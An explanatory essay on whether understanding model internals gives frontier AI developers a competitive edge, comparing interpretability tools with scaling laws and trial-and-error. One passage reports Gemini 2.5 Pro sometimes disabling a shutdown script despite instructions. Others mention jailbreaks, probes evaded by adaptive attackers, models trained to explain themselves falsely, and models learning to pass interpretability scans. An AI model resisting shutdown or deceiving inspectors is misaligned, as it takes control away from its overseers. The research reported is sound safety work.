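# Whether Understanding Model Internals Gives Frontier AI Developers a Competitive Edge

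## What it means to understand a model, and what would count as an edge

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Researchers examine the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and try to work out what those numbers represent and how one step leads to the next. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and much of it is done at the companies that sell them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this research as a foundation for safety, because staff who can explain a model's behaviour are more likely to notice problems that are hard to see from its outputs.

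Some people now make a commercial claim for interpretability as well as a safety one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage". The claim matters to every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, because people and chips used to study existing models can't be used to build the next one. The claim is hard to assess as stated because "understanding a model" can mean several things, which would make money in different ways, if at all.

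### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

Ordinary software follows instructions written by programmers. If a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for tipping. The developers of a language model instead choose an architecture (the layout of the computation), a body of text, and an algorithm for adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The result is a set of large tables of numbers that can summarise a contract, though nobody had to write down or find out how they do it. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built".

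*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by interpretability researchers, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concedes that AI capabilities do not require human understanding of models' internal mechanisms. Models became useful while their makers knew very little about how they work, so anyone who expects understanding to give a developer an edge has to show what it adds.

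How a person would do a task is an unreliable guide to how a model does it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used to add hours on a clock face. On a clock face, a person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if needed. The model used a method built from Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers recognised it only after examining the model's internals.

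### The tools

When a model processes text, each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every word, so "Dallas" and "carrot" produce different lists at the same layer.

Early researchers tried to read such a list one entry, or neuron, at a time. Some neurons made sense, but others responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. The concepts can overlap because only a few are active at any moment. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept people can recognise. One feature that Anthropic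 found corresponds to music genres that express discontent.

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers. The first layer turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and a training penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero. The second is trained to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. Anthropic used this method to extract more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. The rebuilding loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a set of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

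In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models are legible as they stand. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, though the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak responses. If this is right, studying a model would be much cheaper, because nobody would need to train a second network to untangle the first. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

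A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of a computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas, which then lead to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate step to reach its answer. Tracing a circuit took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

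Probes require fewer resources and are less ambitious. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each word's activations by a fixed list of weights, averages the results over the prompt, and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. Training finds weights that separate labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

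Steering changes a model's activations rather than reading them. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, its responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The newest tools describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For instance, an oracle asked what tone the assistant takes should reply that it is formal and professional. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers in training. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and they rewarded descriptions that made the rebuilding accurate. The rebuilt activations recover 60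 to 80% of the variation in the originals. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions pointed to a fixed assumption that the user's first language was Russian, and the researchers then found faulty training data behind it. The descriptions can also contain made-up details, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading them for themes and checking them by other means. Each description requires generating hundreds of words of text, so it is too expensive to produce one for every word of a long transcript.

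### Three kinds of knowledge

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as tighter control or a better design. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that seeks this knowledge by reverse-engineering what a model has learned. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 by running two paths in parallel, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit, and then combining the results. Someone who knows this can predict something about how Claude will handle sums it has never seen.

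Developers also have a great deal of recipe knowledge, meaning they have learned by experiment which training choices produce good models. Scaling laws are the standard example. A common form is L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers fit the remaining constants to the results of many small training runs, then use the curve to forecast how a far larger model will perform before paying to train it. L, N and D can all be measured without looking inside the model. The formula includes no features or circuits, and it would work equally well if the model added numbers by some other method. Interpretability researchers also rely on recipe knowledge. To get better probes, Kramár and colleagues trained them from many random starting points, kept the ones that scored best, and used an automated search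 to look for better designs.

Another possible edge is the ability to give a customer a reason for a decision. A bank that turns down a mortgage may have to tell the applicant why, and Amodei names mortgage assessment as a field where opacity is a legal obstacle to using these models at all. The applicant wants an account of one decision. Knowing how the model handles mortgage applications in general might help produce that account, but a developer can also get one without that knowledge by asking the model. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which is made after the fact and may not match the computation behind the decision. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they had found a different method inside the model.

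Much of the disagreement about the value of understanding comes from switching between these meanings. When an executive says that the company knows how to build excellent models and a critic replies that nobody knows how the models work, both can be right, because the executive is talking about recipes and the critic about mechanisms. A vendor who promises "explainable AI" may mean neither.

### Routes to an edge, and the test for them

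A competitive edge is a gain in quality, cost, price or market access that rivals cannot quickly match. Understanding a model's internals could give a developer an edge in several ways. A developer who knew which computations a model does badly might design an architecture that does them better. Evidence from inside the model might make training cheaper or more effective, for example by exposing bad data. Some buyers might pay extra for a model whose workings the seller can inspect. A developer who could give reasons for automated decisions could sell where the law requires them and others cannot. Finally, a developer with good evidence that a powerful model is safe could release it sooner than a rival still in doubt. This last route became more important over the year to December 2026, as Anthropic's interpretability team turned towards near-term safety work. *Interpretability team priorities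 update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that shift.

Whatever the route, a gain counts as an edge only if it exceeds what the same money would buy from black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and if rivals cannot copy it quickly.

It is easy to skip comparing white-box methods, which use a model's internals, with black-box methods, which don't. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a case where white-box methods turned out to be unnecessary. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that two instructions conflicted, and reworded the prompt so that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time.

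In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten facts about a case. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, with or without the output of one white-box interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any of the tools. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient methods, which estimate how much the answer would change if each fact changed slightly, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

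This pattern has a general explanation, and Zhong and colleagues prove a version of it. Let Y be the model's answer to a new case X, D the decisions already observed, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting Y by at most √(½·I(Y; W | D, V, X)), where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool only repeats the model's own explanation, I is zero and accuracy does not improve, however impressive the tool looks on its own.

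The model in these experiments has two billion parameters and the rules are artificial, so the exact figures will not carry over to frontier systems. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that perform poorly in such a favourable setting are unlikely to do well in a harder one. That seems fair for the tools they tried, which did not include natural language autoencoders. Their matched budget counts queries but not the cost of running the tool, so the expensive methods would compare less well if the budget were measured in money.

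In tests on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues found their best probes about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same screening, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes are so cheap because they use activations the model has already computed while answering. Passing the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model produced fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. They remain weak against attackers who adapt to them, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes pick up correlations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. A saving of this size is strong evidence that access to internals has commercial value, but much weaker evidence for the value of understanding, because an engineer can train a good probe without knowing the mechanism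 behind the pattern it detects. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found probes comparable to mid-sized language-model monitors at far lower cost, but it leaves open whether internals reveal anything that outputs cannot.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used steering to audit models for bias on credit-scoring and judicial tasks. It reports substantial bias in most of the models, where the standard black-box audit often showed little. A different black-box audit, which added masculine and feminine names to the cases, also exposed the bias. With steering, auditors didn't have to guess which words to change, but a correct guess was enough to find the bias without access to the models' internals.

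Black-box methods may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning to check. Results from older models may therefore understate the value of white-box tools, and a tool that added nothing in 2025 could be worth using on a later model.

Every frontier developer can already read the activations of its own models, so this access distinguishes these companies from their customers and outside auditors but not from one another. Methods also spread quickly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and working autoencoders for several open models, and they note that Chalnev independently developed a closely related technique at about the same time. But a rival cannot download what a developer learns by applying such a tool to its own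 unreleased models and training data.

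## The case that understanding will pay

People who expect interpretability to make money give two main reasons. Some customers will not use a model that nobody can explain, so a developer who can explain its models could win their business. Amodei relies mostly on this argument. A developer who can see what a model is learning during training could also build better models with fewer failed attempts. This argument comes mainly from Goodfire, which develops and sells interpretability tools.

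Amodei and Goodfire both have money at stake. Amodei runs a company that sells models, and he writes that it also invests in interpretability startups. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announces that investors have valued the company at $1.25 billion. Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, as do its chief executive, Eric Ho, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath. Amodei thanks McGrath for comments on a draft of his essay, so the two companies' arguments are not fully independent.

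### Customers who cannot use an opaque model

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argues that AI models are often excluded from high-stakes financial work and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits of what a model might do, and a small number of mistakes could cause great harm. Better interpretability would narrow the range of possible errors, so a developer that had it could sell to customers its rivals cannot serve. Amodei expects the advantage to be greatest in industries that especially value explanations. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Ho similarly argues that interpretability will become critical as AI takes on roles in which failure has serious consequences.

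Ordinary testing can't fully meet this need. Suppose a bank tries a model on 10,000 past payments and finds no errors. It can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000, but only for payments like the ones it tried, and a fraudster will look for one that is different. Someone who knew how the model approves payments might be able to rule out whole classes of error without trying every case. Amodei makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers can only find them by trial, and he thinks looking inside a model might let developers block them systematically.

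A firm limit on errors is difficult to establish because it requires knowing everything in the model that could affect the decision. Circuit tracing captures only part of the computation, so an error could come from the rest. An explanation of one decision is easier to produce but less useful to the bank, which could have an accurate account of why the model approved one payment and still not know what it would do with the next. The bank can also limit the damage without interpretability, by capping the payments the model may approve alone or having staff review large ones. The argument for interpretability is therefore strongest where such controls are expensive or where the law requires a reason for the decision, as it can for mortgages.

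The sentence about a "unique advantage" is also weaker as a forecast than it looks out of context. Just before it, Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and just after it he tells competitors who don't want Anthropic to have such an advantage to invest more themselves. He wants them to invest because he thinks the research makes powerful AI safer, which gives him a reason to make the commercial benefit sound large. If he persuades them, they catch up and the advantage shrinks. He also commits only to "trying". The sentence is decent evidence that he thought a commercial use plausible enough to worry a rival, but not of how likely or large the benefit would be.

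Amodei sounded more modest in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In its *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that interpretability had "no commercial value" for the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that some value was only starting to appear in the distance. He had a reason to play the value down, so this isn't clearly an admission against his own interest. The interviewer had just asked him to answer a cynic who thinks Anthropic's mission is marketing, and he offered the interpretability team as proof that the company pays for things that don't earn money. His two statements are compatible, since this one describes the past and the earlier one a hope. He also says that Anthropic had published all of this work so that others could benefit, which is harder to reconcile with an advantage that only Anthropic would have.

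Amodei gives dates for the scientific progress he expects, but not for the commercial benefits. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years of his essay. If the commercial claim is right, there should be some signs by December 2026. Customers in finance or medicine would be choosing Claude, or paying more for it, because of what Anthropic can show them about its internals, and rivals would be spending more to keep up. The evidence on rivals is mixed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. The team stayed in the field but moved away from the kind of research that most excited Amodei.

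### Replacing trial and error in training

Goodfire's claim matters more for the competition between frontier developers, because it concerns the quality of every model they build. The company uses the term "intentional design" for using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), McGrath describes current training as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective in ways they hope will help, and train again. He grants that scaling laws help them forecast the overall result, but not which behaviors the model will learn along the way. In control engineering terms, training is an open loop, like a heater on a timer. McGrath wants a closed loop, like a heater with a thermostat, in which developers measure the effect of training and correct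 it as they go.

His worked example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire starts from the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if its activations shifted slightly. Let g(t) be the gradient at word t of a text with T words, dᵢ the direction in the activations that represents feature i, and aᵢ(t) how active that feature is. The score for the feature is

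sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ aᵢ(t) ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩,

where the angle brackets measure how far the two directions line up. A score far from zero means that training on this text would push strongly on that feature. Pirate speech and maths both scored highly, but so did encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which nobody had meant to teach. Since the features have labels in ordinary words, a person or another AI model can read the list and choose which lessons to keep.

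Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not discard the lesson, because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath reports that other algorithms avoid this problem. He concedes that a developer could also fix the pirate example by conventional means, such as generating maths solutions in plain English, but claims that intentional design has the advantage of working on each example during training without extra data.

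Understanding a model's internals could also help developers make better use of human feedback. An expert who writes that an answer is correct but too wordy gives far more information than a score out of ten, but most training methods use only the score. With labelled features, developers could use the comment to change the parts of the model responsible for wordiness. McGrath expects most of the early benefit in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, because the model's internal structure is mostly in place by then.

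McGrath anticipates an objection from the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which use more computation have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge. He replies that Goodfire plans to spend extra computation on the training step itself, with one model deciding what another should learn from each example, rather than write networks by hand. Goodfire expects to gain much more from scale as a result. This answer holds only if the supervising model improves the outcome more than spending the same computation on ordinary training would.

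Ho states the ambition most broadly, saying in Goodfire's funding announcement that interpretability will let people "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". The announcement also calls black-box training an "unnecessary handicap". Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* compares the tools AI developers lack to those of software engineers, who take for granted that they can understand, edit and debug what they build. Goodfire's product page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, offers to take customers "from alchemy to precision engineering".

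The comparison with alchemy is apt in one way, because alchemists could make acids and alloys from recipes without knowing what an element was, much as frontier developers make good models from recipe knowledge. Chemistry eventually allowed people to design new substances, but that took a long time. William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye by accident in 1856, decades after chemists had a sound theory of the elements. A correct theory can take many years to produce better results than trial and error. McGrath's own comparison, with the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering, is more useful here, because breeders were already getting good results and the new method had to improve on them.

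According to McGrath, the techniques of early 2026 could shape only relatively simple behaviours, and researchers still had to find ways to keep their tools accurate while the model changed during training. Goodfire reports that it halved one model's hallucinations by using internal signals in training, so the idea has some evidence behind it. Establishing a competitive edge would require comparing two developers that start from the same model and spend the same amount, one on internal signals and the other on better data and conventional feedback. If McGrath is right about scale, the advantage from internal signals should also grow as models get larger, and a benefit that shrank instead would be evidence against his view.

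Using interpretability successfully in training could also undermine the case Amodei makes to customers. He wants to use it as an independent check, like a medical scan, before a model's release. If the developer has already trained the model with the same tool, the model may have learned to produce a clean scan without being any safer. McGrath acknowledges the tension and suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing. A customer who pays for inspection would need some assurance that the developer had kept the two sets separate.

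### Cammarata's case that models are already legible

Both arguments become more plausible if understanding a model takes little effort, which would be the case if Cammarata is right that most neurons are interpretable as they are. Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model that the field used as a standard test case. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If models combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they lack space, the smallest versions should have done so the most. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds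 of car.

Cammarata also re-examined evidence he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this as a sign that the model was storing the car there for later use. He now reports that no later part of the model uses that combination. The famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

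He says many language-model neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed those responses one from another. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. His audit of Qwen3-32B found one main job for 90% of neurons and two related jobs for about 7%, while 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models and criteria, so the gap between them does not measure the field's progress.

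The InceptionV1 result doesn't favour the optimists on the commercial question, because better engineering led to better understanding rather than the reverse. Engineers had designed the architectural improvements to help deep layers learn, and legibility was a side effect.

More systematic evidence followed in November from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), all at Goodfire and including Cammarata. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* covers one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced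 a neuron's strong activations with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The researchers accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

Researchers outside Goodfire have confirmed part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, but adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and Shone did the work in its fellowship programme.

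In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that interpretable neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Using them saves labelling and training, but probes already took few resources to build.

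Other results suggest that larger models still take more work to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each word rose about twentyfold, so a single output of a larger model would take more work to explain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. If so, the concepts there would still need to be separated.

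The strongest doubts are about how much a readable neuron explains. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because being able to read most neurons individually doesn't explain how they work together to produce the model's output. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

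The essay has nonetheless attracted interest from at least one frontier developer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. His interest is better evidence of demand than anything Goodfire publishes about itself, but it isn't evidence that Cammarata is right, and Altman may have wanted the work for safety as much as for profit.

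Cammarata's hypothesis predicts that neurons will be just as legible in models that Goodfire has never examined, and that researchers who work directly with neurons will start getting better practical results than those who train sparse autoencoders. Outsiders can check this on open models, as several did within weeks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though it expects that at least some will. The companies can test this themselves. If the techniques work, each company will be able to read its own models with little effort, which would make understanding more useful but harder for any one of them to claim as a unique advantage.

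## The case that progress does not need understanding

Sceptics can accept that researchers are getting better at interpreting models and still doubt that this helps anyone build them. Language models improved enormously over a decade when nobody could explain how they worked. The sceptics credit more computing power, more data and many experiments, and they expect the same factors to decide which developer leads in future.

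### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards), made the best-known case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the essay that McGrath tried to answer. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine built around massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

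Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. With a fixed amount, human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system, so they spend their time adding it. Then far more computation becomes available, and the added knowledge makes that computation harder to use.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton criticizes people who build their own knowledge into a system. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to interpretability researchers, who study what a system has learned for itself and don't stop it from learning more. But Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. That advice does apply to much of interpretability, because a list of labelled features is a fairly simple way to think about a model's contents.

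Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but says the gains later level off. A short-term gain may be all a frontier developer needs, because its rivals will release new models within months. The gain would still have to exceed what the same staff and chips could have achieved by scaling up.

### Predicting a model's quality without looking inside

Scaling laws show how far a developer can get this way. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the curve introduced earlier to more than 400 training runs. Researchers call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the work:

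L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and L is the average error in predicting the next token. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with an unlimited number of parameters and unlimited training text, because language is partly unpredictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

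Suppose a developer has enough compute for 5 × 10²³ operations. It could train a model with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, as DeepMind did with its earlier model Gopher. The formula predicts an error of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. The data term is about five times the parameter term, which suggests that the model is too big for the amount of text. A model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text would take the same compute to train, and its predicted error is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.17 = 1.94. An error of 1.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing each token from 7.3 equally likely options, and lowering the error to 1.94 reduces the number of options to 7.0.

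DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed the much larger Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) later found that the published constants fit the original data poorly. The corrected constants still favour the smaller model in this example, though by less than half the margin. Either way, the developer gets a better model for the same money without knowing anything about what the model has learned.

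Engineers have often improved architectures by trial and error too. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tried several new versions of one layer of the Transformer, the architecture he helped invent and that nearly all current language models use. His versions compute two sets of values from the layer's input instead of one and multiply them together, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. Models with these layers predicted text better than models with the usual layer. Shazeer offered no explanation, joking that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." One of these designs, SwiGLU, is now a standard choice.

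The formula does leave a lot out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that prediction error can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of text, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining error, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A developer relying on the Chinchilla law alone would have missed that gain. This adds little to the case for interpretability, though, because a developer can tune reinforcement learning by experiment as well.

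### Where the gains came from

If interpretability had contributed much to progress, it should appear in a breakdown of what made models better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed hundreds of past models to separate the effect of more computing power (compute) from the effect of better methods. It estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew by a factor of about 10 million.

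An estimate like this gives the total but doesn't identify the methods that produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. They measure a new method's efficiency gain as a multiplier f(C), where the new method achieves with compute C/f(C) what the old one achieves with C. If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. Because f depends on C, the gain can be greater in a large training run than in a small one.

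They began with a small Transformer and varied one component at a time, such as the activation function (the simple curve in Shazeer's layers), the normalisation or the optimizer. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Activation functions gave only a small one, so the success that Shazeer credited to divine benevolence was modest. All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

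That is far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, fell further behind as training runs grew. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Moving to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

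Neither change came from interpretability. The Transformer's inventors wanted a translation model that could process all the words of a sentence at once, which makes much better use of parallel hardware. The Chinchilla balance came from fitting curves to training runs. It also corrected an earlier scaling law, which had recommended too little data, partly because its creators had used small models and left some parameters out of the count. Finding the error took a better understanding of how training works, but nobody had to examine a model's features or circuits. Gundlach and colleagues don't credit any of the smaller items to interpretability either.

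The result extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, improved tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), or many small innovations that nobody tested might explain part of that gap. Their estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for bias in the historical data could reduce it about tenfold.

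A bigger problem for the sceptics is that the accounting stops in 2023. Researchers were only starting to apply sparse autoencoders to language models then, so interpretability had little chance to contribute. The record is strong evidence that a developer can make huge progress without understanding model internals, but much weaker evidence about what the tools of 2026 could add.

Gundlach and colleagues also report a result that could support the case for understanding. If the best ideas look ordinary in small experiments and show their advantage only at scale, small trials will miss some of them, and full-scale trials are very expensive. A developer that understood why a design worked might choose better which ideas to scale up. For now, developers usually test each idea at several sizes and compare how quickly the results improve with scale, which also doesn't involve examining the model's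 internals.

Outsiders know less about where recent gains came from. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Since early 2026, the models' prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better data and better methods could each produce a faster decline like this.

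In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from the help of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

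Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work, yet here the company redacted details about how it develops models. Companies usually publish what they can share without losing an advantage, so the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its edge comes mainly from knowing how to develop models. Outsiders can't rule out that some of the redacted material concerns unpublished uses of interpretability.

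### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic is better known for interpretability than any other frontier developer. If understanding gave a large edge, its models should be pulling clearly ahead of its rivals'. But in mid-2025 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Claude led on coding benchmarks, while models from Google and OpenAI were ahead on maths, creative writing and overall reasoning. The charts that Kaplan published in December 2026 show pretraining error falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

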